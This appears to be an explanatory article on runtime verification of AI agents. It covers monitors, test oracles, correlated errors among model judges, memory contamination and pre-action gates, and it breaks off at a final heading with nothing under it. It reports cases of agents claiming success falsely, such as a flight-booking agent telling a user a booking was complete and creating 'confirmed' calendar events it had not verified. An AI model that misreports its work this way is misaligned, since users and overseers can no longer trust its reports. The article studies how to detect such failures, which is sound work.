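# Runtime verification of AI agents against independent ground truth

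## What does it mean to verify an AI agent at run time?

Runtime verification means checking a program while it runs by comparing what it does with a statement of what it should do. It began as a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses logic and mathematics to show that programs are correct. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent may book a flight, pay a supplier, edit a file or pass work to another agent, and it can get any of these wrong and still report success. One way to catch such errors is to compare the agent's actions and statements with evidence that the agent did not produce, such as a database record, a signed log, a source document or a test. This evidence is called the ground truth, or the reference.

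### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Software sends the model its instructions and the history so far. The model returns text or a tool call, which is a structured request to read from or change an outside system. The software runs the call, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model for the next step. The trace is the time-ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. The environment state is the actual condition of the systems the agent acts on, such as the rows in a database or the money in an account.

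An agent's trace can disagree with the actual state. For example, a shop runs three agents. The intake agent reads a complaint and decides that the shop owes the customer 245 dollars. The payment agent calls the refund system with that amount, and the system returns "accepted". The reporting agent then confirms the refund to the customer and writes a note in the customer's file, which later jobs will read. But no money moves, perhaps because the refund system queued the request and a later process dropped it.

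Nothing in the trace looks wrong. The amount is right, the call is well formed, and the message to the customer seems to follow from what came before. The model in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) helps explain why. It represents a run as a sequence of tool calls t₁, t₂, … that change an environment state s according to a rule Δ, so that sₖ₊₁ = Δ(sₖ, tₖ). The agent can't observe s directly and sees only the results that its tools return. The result "accepted" is consistent with a state in which the customer has the money and with one in which she doesn't. Anyone who reads the trace afterwards faces the same ambiguity, however careful they are.

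Studies have documented this. The 245-dollar refund message comes from Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of "false success", meaning a claim of completion that the environment state contradicts. Advani found false success in 3 to 76 percent of the failures examined, depending on the setting, and found that language models asked to judge the traces tended to take a confident closing message as a sign that the work was done. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that clicked through a page, skipped the snapshot that would have shown the result, and announced success anyway. It then created two real calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. Like the note in the refund example, these entries give anyone who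 reads them later no reason to doubt them.

### Monitors and verdicts

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. An online monitor reads events as the run unfolds; an offline monitor works through a recording. The simplest verdict is yes or no, but Leucker and Schallhart think that two values mislead, because a run in progress has a future that the monitor cannot see. They use three. Given a property φ and the trace u observed so far, the verdict is

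- *violated*, if no continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *satisfied*, if every continuation of u satisfies φ;
- *not yet decided*, in all other cases.

In the refund example, one overpayment violates the property "the shop never refunds more than it owes", but no monitor can declare the property satisfied while the run can still continue. The property "the customer eventually gets the money" is satisfied when the payment arrives, but no finite trace can violate it, because the money could still arrive later. If the payment never arrives, a monitor for that property will stay at "not yet decided" forever.

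Adding a deadline to a property that says something must eventually happen lets a monitor detect when it hasn't happened in time. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) describes logics that attach time intervals to properties, so a monitor can find "the money arrives within three working days" violated on the fourth day. It also describes a cruder method, which treats the trace as finished when it stops and counts any unmet "eventually" property as false. This method suits a review of completed runs better than a check on a live one.

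A monitor may also be unable to determine the current state. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs each tool action with a read-only check that returns True, False or Unknown. The check needs Unknown because many systems are eventually consistent, so a change can take a while to become visible. A query one second after the refund call may find no payment simply because it ran too early.

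Still, the choice of logic matters less than what the monitor reads. Bartocci and colleagues use the word "event" for any observation of the system, whether a recorded action or a snapshot of its state, and point out that the choice of events determines how much one can know about the system. If the only events are the agent's own messages and calls and the replies it received, the monitor cannot resolve the ambiguity of "accepted", but it can tell the two states apart if it also queries the payment ledger directly. Verification against ground truth is runtime verification in which some events come from outside the agent's account of its work.

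*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) provides some evidence of what happens without independent ground truth. It reports a test of a monitor that read only material the agent had already produced and withheld answers that looked suspect. On three open-weight models, the monitor withheld between 13 and 55 percent of answers, and the share of wrong answers reaching the user fell by 4 to 24 points. But withholding the same number of answers at random would have done at least as well, because only 30 to 45 percent of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 43 to 55 percent of all answers.

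This result covers one monitor on a few models, so it doesn't rule out detecting false successes from traces. Advani trained simple text classifiers that did this fairly well, but needed the final database state to know which training runs had failed. The classifiers therefore still depended on outside evidence during training.

### Ground truth and the oracle problem

Software testers met the underlying difficulty decades ago, because testing a program requires knowing what the right answer would be. A test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, is a procedure that tells right behaviour from wrong, and finding one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) gathered 694 publications on this problem and related topics. It defines ground truth as an ideal oracle G that always gives the right answer, though nobody can know G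 except in the most trivial cases. G is used to judge the oracles people actually have. An oracle D is sound if G accepts everything that D accepts, and complete if D accepts everything that G accepts.

In the refund example, an oracle that passes every run in which the refund system returned "accepted" is unsound, because it passes the run in which the customer gets nothing. If the oracle instead requires the money to reach the customer's bank account within a minute, it is incomplete, because it rejects valid refunds that take two days to clear. According to Barr and colleagues, oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and when no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what the system should have done.

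In practice, "ground truth" means the best available evidence, which can be wrong. The payment ledger is better evidence than the word "accepted", and the bank's statement is probably better than the ledger. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), an experiment on whether agents can report their own progress, took task success from a typed state store (a database with declared fields) rather than from the agents' reports. The experimenters still had to rebuild the environment three times after finding defects, including one in a check on a time field and another in the check that replaced it.

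Ground truth is easy to confuse with grounding. Grounding means giving the model relevant data to work from, such as the customer's order history, while ground truth is what somebody judges the result by. The agents in the example may have had excellent grounding, with the right order and the current refund policy, but that didn't ensure that the money arrived. The same data can serve both purposes. The order table grounds the intake agent when the agent reads it to work out the amount, and it is a reference when a separate check reads it to test that amount. The check has to read the table itself rather than reuse the rows the agent quoted, because the agent may have misquoted them.

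### Testing, proof and observability

Testing happens mostly before release, on inputs that somebody chose. Runtime verification checks the system on whatever inputs arrive in use, and Leucker and Schallhart remark that a monitor built into the finished system amounts to "testing forever". In the shop's case, engineers might test the payment agent against a practice copy of the refund system that always pays out. The agent would pass every time, because the fault is in the live queue, which the practice copy doesn't have.

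Static proof can cover runs that have not happened yet. In model checking, a program searches every possible run of a mathematical model of the system; in theorem proving, people derive the system's correctness much as they would prove a theorem. Both methods need a faithful model of the system, and nobody has one for a language model. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that language models are random in their outputs, continually updated and opaque in their reasoning, which makes proof before deployment impractical and leaves observable behaviour as the thing to check. A runtime monitor can treat the agent as a black box. Its task is also easier than a model checker's because it checks only whether one trace is acceptable, not whether all of them are, but it gives no assurance about any other run.

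Observability means recording what a system does in enough detail that people can reconstruct it later, without judging whether it was right. Bartocci and colleagues draw a similar line between verification, which implies some standard of correctness, and monitoring, which implies only observation, though they warn that their own field does not use these words consistently. A full recording of the refund run would contain an orderly sequence of calls ending in "accepted" and a polite message. It would help an investigation, but somebody would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong.

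In Leucker and Schallhart's strict definition, runtime verification only detects violations, and stopping or repairing the program is a separate task that builds on it. Work on agents tends to combine detection and intervention, because a monitor that sits between the agent and its tools can block a call as easily as report it.

### From formal methods to agents

The field of runtime verification grew out of a 2001 workshop, which became a yearly conference in 2010. By late 2025, Ferrando could cite several systems that monitor language models. RvLLM checks a model's responses against rules from the relevant domain and makes the model retry or abstain when a response breaks one. Pro2Guard summarises an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving from one situation to the next, and uses it to estimate the chance of an unsafe outcome in advance. Some later work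 is much simpler, such as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which uses short Python conditions on the arguments of a tool call and the contents of the database.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They call runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on an agent, but the guarantees they found cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. They also give seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

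Security guidance also took up run-time verification, out of concern that one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, published a list for agents in December 2025 and says that more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to it. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists cascading failures as entry ASI08. In these failures, false signals pass through automated pipelines and do more damage as they go. The trade outlet SC Media reported that OWASP associates them with symptoms such as rapid spread and feedback loops that repeatedly trigger the same unsafe action. In September 2026, OWASP released an Agent Control Standard and a new edition of its separate list for language-model applications, which it mapped to the agent list.

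*Cascading failures in agentic AI* (January 2026), a guide to ASI08 by the security vendor Adversa AI, uses the phrase "independent ground truth". The guide recommends runtime verification alongside observability and architectural isolation, which limits how far a fault can spread. It describes three methods of runtime verification. The first prevents an agent from executing an action it has planned until a separate layer has validated the plan. The second requires several agents to agree on critical decisions. The third, "ground truth anchoring", continuously compares an agent's beliefs and outputs with authoritative outside sources.

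Adversa AI sells security services and offers no measurements for any of the three devices, so its guide is useful only as a formulation. Of the three, only anchoring requires outside evidence. A validation layer may not consult any, and several agents that have read the same "accepted" response can all agree that a refund happened when it did not.

### Where a check could go

The refund run can be checked in at least eight places. In the table, we assume that 245 dollars is the right amount and that the ledger is up to date.

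| Point in the run | What the check compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent states the amount | 245 dollars with the order record and the refund policy | Satisfied |
| The intake agent hands over to the payment agent | Amount and order number in the message with those in the intake agent's decision | Satisfied |
| Before the refund call runs | The call's arguments with the order record, earlier refunds and the spending limit | Satisfied |
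| The refund system replies | "Accepted" with the documented meaning of that status | Not yet decided |
| After the call | The payment ledger, freshly queried, with the expected payment of 245 dollars | Not yet decided; violated once the deadline passes |
| Before the message to the customer goes out | "Your refund has gone through" with the ledger | Violated |
| Before a later job relies on the note | The note with the ledger | Violated |
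| At the end of the month | All refunds in the notes with the bank statement | Violated |

The check on the customer message can finish sooner than the check on the payment itself. Checking that "the money will arrive within three days" can take three days, but "your refund has gone through" is a claim about the past, so the ledger can show immediately that it is false. If the reporting agent had written "we have submitted your refund", the message would have been true and would have passed the check.

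The first three checks correctly pass, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose instead that the shop owed the customer $24.50, the intake agent misplaced the decimal point, and the refund system paid out promptly. The check on the stated amount would catch the error, but the query after the call would return "satisfied" because it would find the $245 that the payment agent had requested.

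## What makes a reference independent of the agent it checks?

A reference is independent only with respect to a particular claim. In the decimal-point example, the payment ledger can show whether the shop paid out $245, but not whether $245 was the right amount.

One test for independence is whether the reference would still hold the right value if the agent got the claim wrong. For the refund amount, the order table passes this test and the ledger fails it.

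A reference can lack independence because the agent writes it, the agent selects it, or the same cause misleads both. Selection is easy to overlook. Suppose the intake agent confuses order 1043 with order 1034 and passes the wrong number along. A check that looks up order 1034 finds a real order in a table that no agent can edit, and the total matches the agent's figure. To catch this error, the check has to take the order number from the customer's complaint. Shared causes are harder to find because access rights don't reveal them. For example, an agent and a checker that use the same badly scanned receipt may both read 24.50 as 245.

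### The kinds of reference

The table applies these questions to nine kinds of reference. The entries describe typical arrangements, and a particular company's may differ.

| Reference | Who writes it | Who selects the item | How fresh it is | Errors it can share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of record, such as the order table | Staff and business software, sometimes agents | The check, unless the agent supplies the order number | Seconds to minutes old | Any value that an agent entered |
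| Runtime log | The software that runs the tool calls | The check | Immediate | Wrong arguments and misleading replies, which it copies exactly |
| Third-party record, such as a bank statement or carrier scan | The bank or carrier | The check, by payment or parcel number | Minutes to days old | Wrong instructions that the third party carried out |
| Sensor, such as a warehouse scale | The device | Whoever installed it | Seconds old | A bad calibration, if the agent reads the same device |
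| Source document, such as a contract | Its author | Often the agent, which finds the passage | Fixed until the next version | Mistakes in the document |
| Executable test | An engineer or the agent | Whoever chooses which tests to run | As old as its last revision | A misreading of the specification |
| Written policy | Managers or regulators | Often the agent or its search tool | Fixed until the next version | A wrong reading of an unclear rule |
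| Human decision | A reviewer | Often the agent, which prepares the case | Minutes to days old | Whatever the agent's summary leaves out |
| Second model | The model, when asked | Whoever designs the check | Immediate | Training data, prompts, retrieved documents and common misconceptions |

No reference in the table is reliable for every claim. A bank statement is strong evidence that money arrived, but not that the payment was correct, because banks also carry out mistaken payments. A runtime log, even one made of signed receipts, proves only that a call was made with certain arguments and got a certain reply.

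When the reference is a document or policy, the main risk is that the agent selects which part gets checked. An agent can quote a genuine clause that allows a refund and miss the clause on the next page that limits it to 30 days. A check that only confirms the quotation will still pass, so the check needs to do its own search, or at least read the whole policy. A human reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has the same problem, because they can't tell from "customer is owed $245" that the decimal point is misplaced.

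More independent references often take longer to arrive. The runtime log is available immediately but contains the agent's own arguments, while the bank's record comes from outside the company and may arrive two days later. A shop can check the log when the agent acts and the bank's record when it arrives, though by then the money may be hard to recover.

### What a shared cause costs

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent errs on 10 percent of tasks and a checker misses 20 percent of errors, whatever their cause. Then 2 percent of tasks (0.10 × 0.20) contain an error that goes undetected.

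Now suppose that 30 percent of the agent's errors have a cause that the checker shares. The checker misses all of those and still misses 20 percent of the rest.

- Share of errors missed: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44
- Share of tasks with an unseen error: 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.044, or 4.4 percent

The checker now catches 56 percent of errors instead of 80 percent. An engineer who tests it by planting random errors may never notice the difference, because planted errors have different causes from the agent's own. A fairer test uses the agent's real mistakes, identified from an outside record.

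The same thing happens to a vote. Take three agents that each give a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, on a question with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three agents are wrong:

- Exactly two wrong: 3 × 0.10² × 0.90 = 0.027
- All three wrong: 0.10³ = 0.001
- Majority wrong: 0.028, or 2.8 percent

Next, suppose a common cause makes all three wrong in 5 percent of cases. Each agent is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, so its error rate x in the remaining cases satisfies 0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, which gives x ≈ 0.053.

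- Majority wrong when the common cause is absent: 3x²(1 − x) + x³ ≈ 0.008
- Majority wrong overall: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percent

The vote still beats a single agent, but adding agents can never bring the error rate below 5 percent. Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence that an answer is right. With the common cause, about one unanimous answer in 17 is wrong, compared with about one in 730 when errors are independent.

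*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of this model, in which nine voters each err with probability p in normal cases and r when a shared failure occurs. The example above sets r to 1. During a shared failure, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely if r is below one half, and a wrong majority more likely if r is above it.

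Some designs assume that their checks are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats repeated calls to one model as independent if they use different random seeds, and cites earlier work on reasoning tasks in support. That may be reasonable for random errors. But a new seed only changes which words the model picks, so it can't remove a misconception from training or a misleading document from the prompt.

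### Programs written separately

Engineers working on aircraft and reactors faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The usual reliability calculations assume that the versions fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and counted a failure whenever a version crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from that of a heavily tested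 "gold" program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Copying doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, because those in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers when numbers have limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and thought the specification was sound.

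Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that experiments at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the main UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code without testing whether failures coincided, and that quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 other programs, whose researchers included one of the critics, which also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether failures were independent.

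The reply also gives a good reason not to dismiss voting. The average version failed on 0.0007 of inputs, while a vote of three versions failed on 0.00004, about one seventeenth as often. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.000001 of inputs, about one fortieth of the observed rate.

Testing can't always show whether a reference is independent either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify an assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. They also find the non-experimental arguments for that assumption too weak.

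Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200-test screen. On a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68 percent of the possible groups never failed.

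Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Executable tests used as a reference can have the same problem. If one agent writes a program and a similar agent writes its tests from the same ambiguous sentence, the tests may require the program's incorrect behaviour.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

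A second model is the easiest reference to install, but it may share the errors of the model it checks, even if it comes from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

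Models from the same developer shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and, where known, size and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. The fact that two models come from different vendors is therefore only weak evidence that their errors are independent.

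Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined what this does to a model that judges other models. They measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the chance term allows for each model's accuracy, so that two good models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

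For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct on 71 percent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B correct on 67 percent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51 percent right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the trend.

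Work from 2026 expresses the loss as a number of votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means no linear relationship between their errors and 1 means that they always err together, their effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected from independent judges of the same quality. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer,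 so some of the "errors" may be debatable readings, but that can't easily explain why nine models chose the same ones.

Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On one dataset, each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote scored 93.3 percent on that dataset, compared with 92 percent for the average judge. On a second dataset, it scored 68 percent, compared with 71 percent for the average judge. The three agents in the worked example have a lower error correlation, 0.47, so the common cause assumed there is not extreme.

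Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models added independence. On the first dataset, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But mixing didn't always produce the best vote. The mixed panel scored 91.5 percent on the first dataset, below the three leading models, and 71.3 percent on the second, above them.

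Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two specialised scoring models and finds that the two kinds make correlated errors. These experiments concern answers and ratings, not agent actions such as refunds or file edits, so their exact numbers won't transfer to agents. But they show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges, and that measuring how much weaker requires some correct answers from another source.

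### When a vote among agents still helps

A vote helps when errors are mostly random slips. If one run in ten misplaces a decimal point when reading a receipt, a majority vote of three runs will usually give the correct amount. Voting also works better when the voters are about equally good, because several weaker models can outvote the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. When models failed on a question, on average 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option.

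At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of those questions, but voting could not identify the right answer. A legal text could have settled many of those disagreements, and in the refund example one ledger query is more useful than any number of further opinions about the word "accepted".

A system can also treat disagreement as an alarm, without deciding which output is right. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and disconnected the system when their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. This works well when stopping is safe, but it misses errors that all the programs share. In the example with the common cause, the three agents disagree in about 14 percent of cases. Sending all of those cases to a perfect human reviewer would cut the final error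 rate only from 5.8 to 5.0 percent, because the remaining errors are cases where all three agents give the same wrong answer.

### When an agent's mistake becomes the reference

A reference can be independent when an engineer sets it up and lose its independence later, even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose the customer complains again a month after the reporting agent put its false note about the refund in her file. Another agent states that she has received her money, and a check compares that statement with the note. The check passes because the reference now contains the first agent's error.

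Ordinary quality filters don't catch incorrect memories. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers "Alice graduated in 2015" when the conversation gave 2012. The wrong fact is as relevant, recent and new as the right one, so a filter that scores those qualities will keep it. *ConsistencyGate* proposes checking each new memory against its source before storing it.

Checking an entry for consistency with a source is a very different test from checking it for consistency with earlier notes. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions from a store and added their answers to it. The store contained false entries from the start, and nothing was ever deleted. Most runs ended with a store that was either mostly true or mostly false. A gate that admitted only entries consistent with those already in the store favoured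 the false majority, and raised the false share to 99.3 percent for every model.

In the same work, when every retrieved entry was false, models copied the falsehood 71 percent of the time for the real-world facts they knew least well and 41 percent for those they knew best. No model learns a customer's order total from training, so the rate for a business agent is probably closer to 71 percent. However, the experiments are artificial and don't show how often this happens with real company databases. The results also changed considerably when Chen and colleagues altered how the models retrieved entries.

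There are several remedies, and each has a price.

*Provenance labels* record who wrote a value, when, and from what source. A check can then ignore entries that come from agents, or trace them back to the original record. Every program that writes to the store has to apply the labels, and old data may have none. The labels can also disappear when an agent summarises a labelled record in a new note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes work on this problem, including Fides, a system that tracks integrity labels, and NeuroTaint, which focuses on how harmful influence can survive rewording. Even when a label gives a value's origin correctly, the value may be false. Chen and colleagues found that marking entries had no effect unless the marks correlated with which entries were true.

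*Write barriers* hold an agent's entries until an outside record or a person confirms them. The refund note would be held until the bank reported the payment. This stops the error from spreading, but it also delays correct entries, so later agents work from older information. Someone also has to clear the queue, and if a tired reviewer approves everything, errors get through as if there were no barrier.

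*References that the agent cannot edit* include tables to which it has read-only access and records that another company keeps. Read-only access is easy to set up for data that the agent never needs to change. If updating the table is the agent's job, the operator needs a second copy that the agent can't edit or a separate writer for the table, along with a way to correct mistakes in the reference. The restriction must also cover other agents in the chain, because an agent that can't edit the table could ask another agent to do it.

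### Stale and mistaken references

A reference can be fully independent and still be out of date. Suppose the shop's checks read a copy of the ledger that updates every ten minutes. They will miss a refund that has just gone out and pass one that the bank has just returned. Each value therefore needs a time stamp, and a check should return "not yet decided" when the reference is older than the event it has to confirm.

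The check has to find the refund policy that applied on the day of purchase, which may not be the newest version. If the shop shortened its refund period from 60 to 30 days last week, a customer who bought the product before the change may still be entitled to 60 days.

References also contain mistakes, which cause a larger share of alarms as agents improve. Suppose 1 percent of reference values are wrong, independently of the agent. If the agent errs on 10 percent of tasks, then 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9 percent of tasks raise an alarm because only the agent is wrong, and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9 percent because only the reference is wrong. About one alarm in twelve therefore comes from a reference error. If the agent's error rate falls to 1 percent, both figures become 0.99 percent, and half the alarms come from reference errors. Staff who keep finding that the agent was right may start to ignore the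 check.

A check can't detect a mistake that the reference shares with the agent. Knight and Leveson's gold program was another program for the same task, and they acknowledged that all 28 programs could contain the same undetected fault. They considered this very unlikely and noted that it would only strengthen their conclusion. But for a shop, a fault common to its agent and its reference leads to wrong payments that the check doesn't flag. The only way to find such faults is to compare a sample of cases with evidence further removed from both, such as the original receipt or the customer's own account of what arrived.

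### When two authorities disagree

Suppose the ledger shows a $245 refund on Monday, but Tuesday's bank statement doesn't. The two records may still be consistent, because the ledger records a refund when the shop sends it and the statement lists it only after the bank settles it. If the payment is still missing after the refund deadline, the records do conflict, and the bank's should take precedence because it is more direct evidence of whether the refund was paid.

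The shop should choose in advance which record to rely on for each fact. It might use the order table to check what the customer bought, the carrier's scan to check whether the parcel arrived, and the bank's record to check whether the money arrived. Counting how many records agree is a poor substitute, because records copied from the same source amount to one piece of evidence. For example, a sales report, a customer file and a finance dashboard can all show the same refund because all three copy the ledger.

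Some conflicts have no factual answer. If the website promises refunds for 60 days and the internal policy allows 30, no database query can determine which one binds the shop. Somebody with the authority to interpret the rules has to decide, and the shop should record the decision so that the next check can use it. Until then the check should return "not yet decided". If the agent chose between the two documents, it would be selecting the reference used to check it.

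## How can an action be checked before it takes effect?

Once a shop has decided which record to trust for each fact, it can put a check between the agent and the refund system and hold each refund until the check returns an answer. This kind of check, called a gate, runs outside the agent, in the software that carries out tool calls, so the agent can't skip it.

### A refund at the gate

1. The payment agent proposes a tool call, "refund $245 on order 1043". The software holds the call instead of running it.
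2. The gate queries the shop's own systems for the order, any earlier refunds and the agent's spending limit. It takes the order number from the customer's complaint and not from the agent.
3. The gate evaluates its conditions. Does order 1043 exist, and does it belong to this customer? Is $245 the amount due? Has the shop refunded it already? Is the amount within the agent's limit?
4. The gate allows the call, blocks it, or returns a reason so that the agent can revise it.

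If the shop owes $24.50 on order 1043 but the agent has misplaced the decimal point, the gate can return the correct amount. The agent then proposes a corrected call, which the gate checks from the beginning. A plain block suits calls that no revision can fix, such as a request for a refund that has already been paid.

The gate also needs a rule for when it can't complete a check. If the refund ledger is down, a gate that fails open lets the refund through, and one that fails closed holds it. Failing closed makes sense for payments, but every ledger outage then holds up legitimate refunds too.

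Not every monitor can stop a tool call. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) describes AgenticRV, a software layer that connects monitors to common agent frameworks. Ferrando distinguishes decision events, which hold an operation until the monitors have responded, from observation events, which only report it. A log entry labelled "before execution" may come from a component that cannot stop the call. In Ferrando's timings, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor attached and 0.57 milliseconds with one that responded immediately. The layer itself therefore adds little delay, and most of the delay in practice will come from database queries and any model used for the check.

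### Which calls need a gate

Most gates check calls that change state but not calls that only read data. If the intake agent opens the wrong order, it can then open the right one, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Checking every call would also add delay and false alarms for little benefit. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents one such gate, JevAct, which checks "write calls", such as booking, cancelling or changing a setting, and lets most other proposals through. It can also check hand-offs, in which the agent passes the customer to a person or tells her that nothing more can be done. A hand-off ends the agent's attempt to solve the problem, even if it changes no record.

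A wrong read can still lead to a wrong payment. The gate on the payment will catch the error if it reads the order table itself. Reads that send information out of the company are harder to handle. A query to an outside search engine can contain a customer's address, so a gate that protects privacy has to treat the query as a write.

Operators have to sort tools by what they can do, which is easy to get wrong. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a gate for a simulated medical-evacuation agent, with a rule about where casualty records may go. The rule was correct, but they later found that three tools, for creating, copying and summarising records, could put a record in a forbidden place without being checked against it. They added a test that tries every record-placing tool with a forbidden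 destination and requires a refusal each time.

### When the state changes after the check

A gate's answer reflects the records as they were when it read them. Suppose the customer complains twice, by email and by chat, and two payment agents each propose a refund of $245. Each agent's gate queries the ledger at ten o'clock, finds no earlier refund, and allows the call. Both checks were correct when they ran, but the customer gets $490.

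Ferrando gives conditions under which blocking does prevent every unsafe effect:

- every effect passes through the gate;
- checks and effects run one at a time, so the gate always judges a request against what has actually been done;
- the gate rejects every request that would break the rule;
- a rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, really does stop the call.

A gate can keep an agent's history of effects acceptable by checking each effect before it happens. Let L be the set of acceptable histories, including the empty one, let u be the history of effects completed so far, and let x be the effect the agent now proposes. The gate releases x only if the extended history ux is in L. The history starts empty, and therefore in L. It stays in L because a blocked request leaves it unchanged and a released one extends it to ux, which the gate has already checked.

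The two refunds break the second condition. A lock on the order would restore it, because the second gate would have to wait until the first refund had finished and would then find it in the ledger. The database could also enforce the condition by allowing only one refund entry per order, and the software would have to create that entry before calling the payment company. Both methods are harder when somebody else holds the relevant record, since a shop can't lock its bank's systems while it decides whether to act.

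JevAct has a wider gap because its code reads the results of the agent's earlier tool calls instead of querying the database again. If the agent looked up the order 20 minutes ago, the gate checks the action against 20-minute-old data. That probably matters little on a benchmark with one agent and one customer, but a shop with several agents would need to query the database again before each action.

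### A gate tested on eleven models

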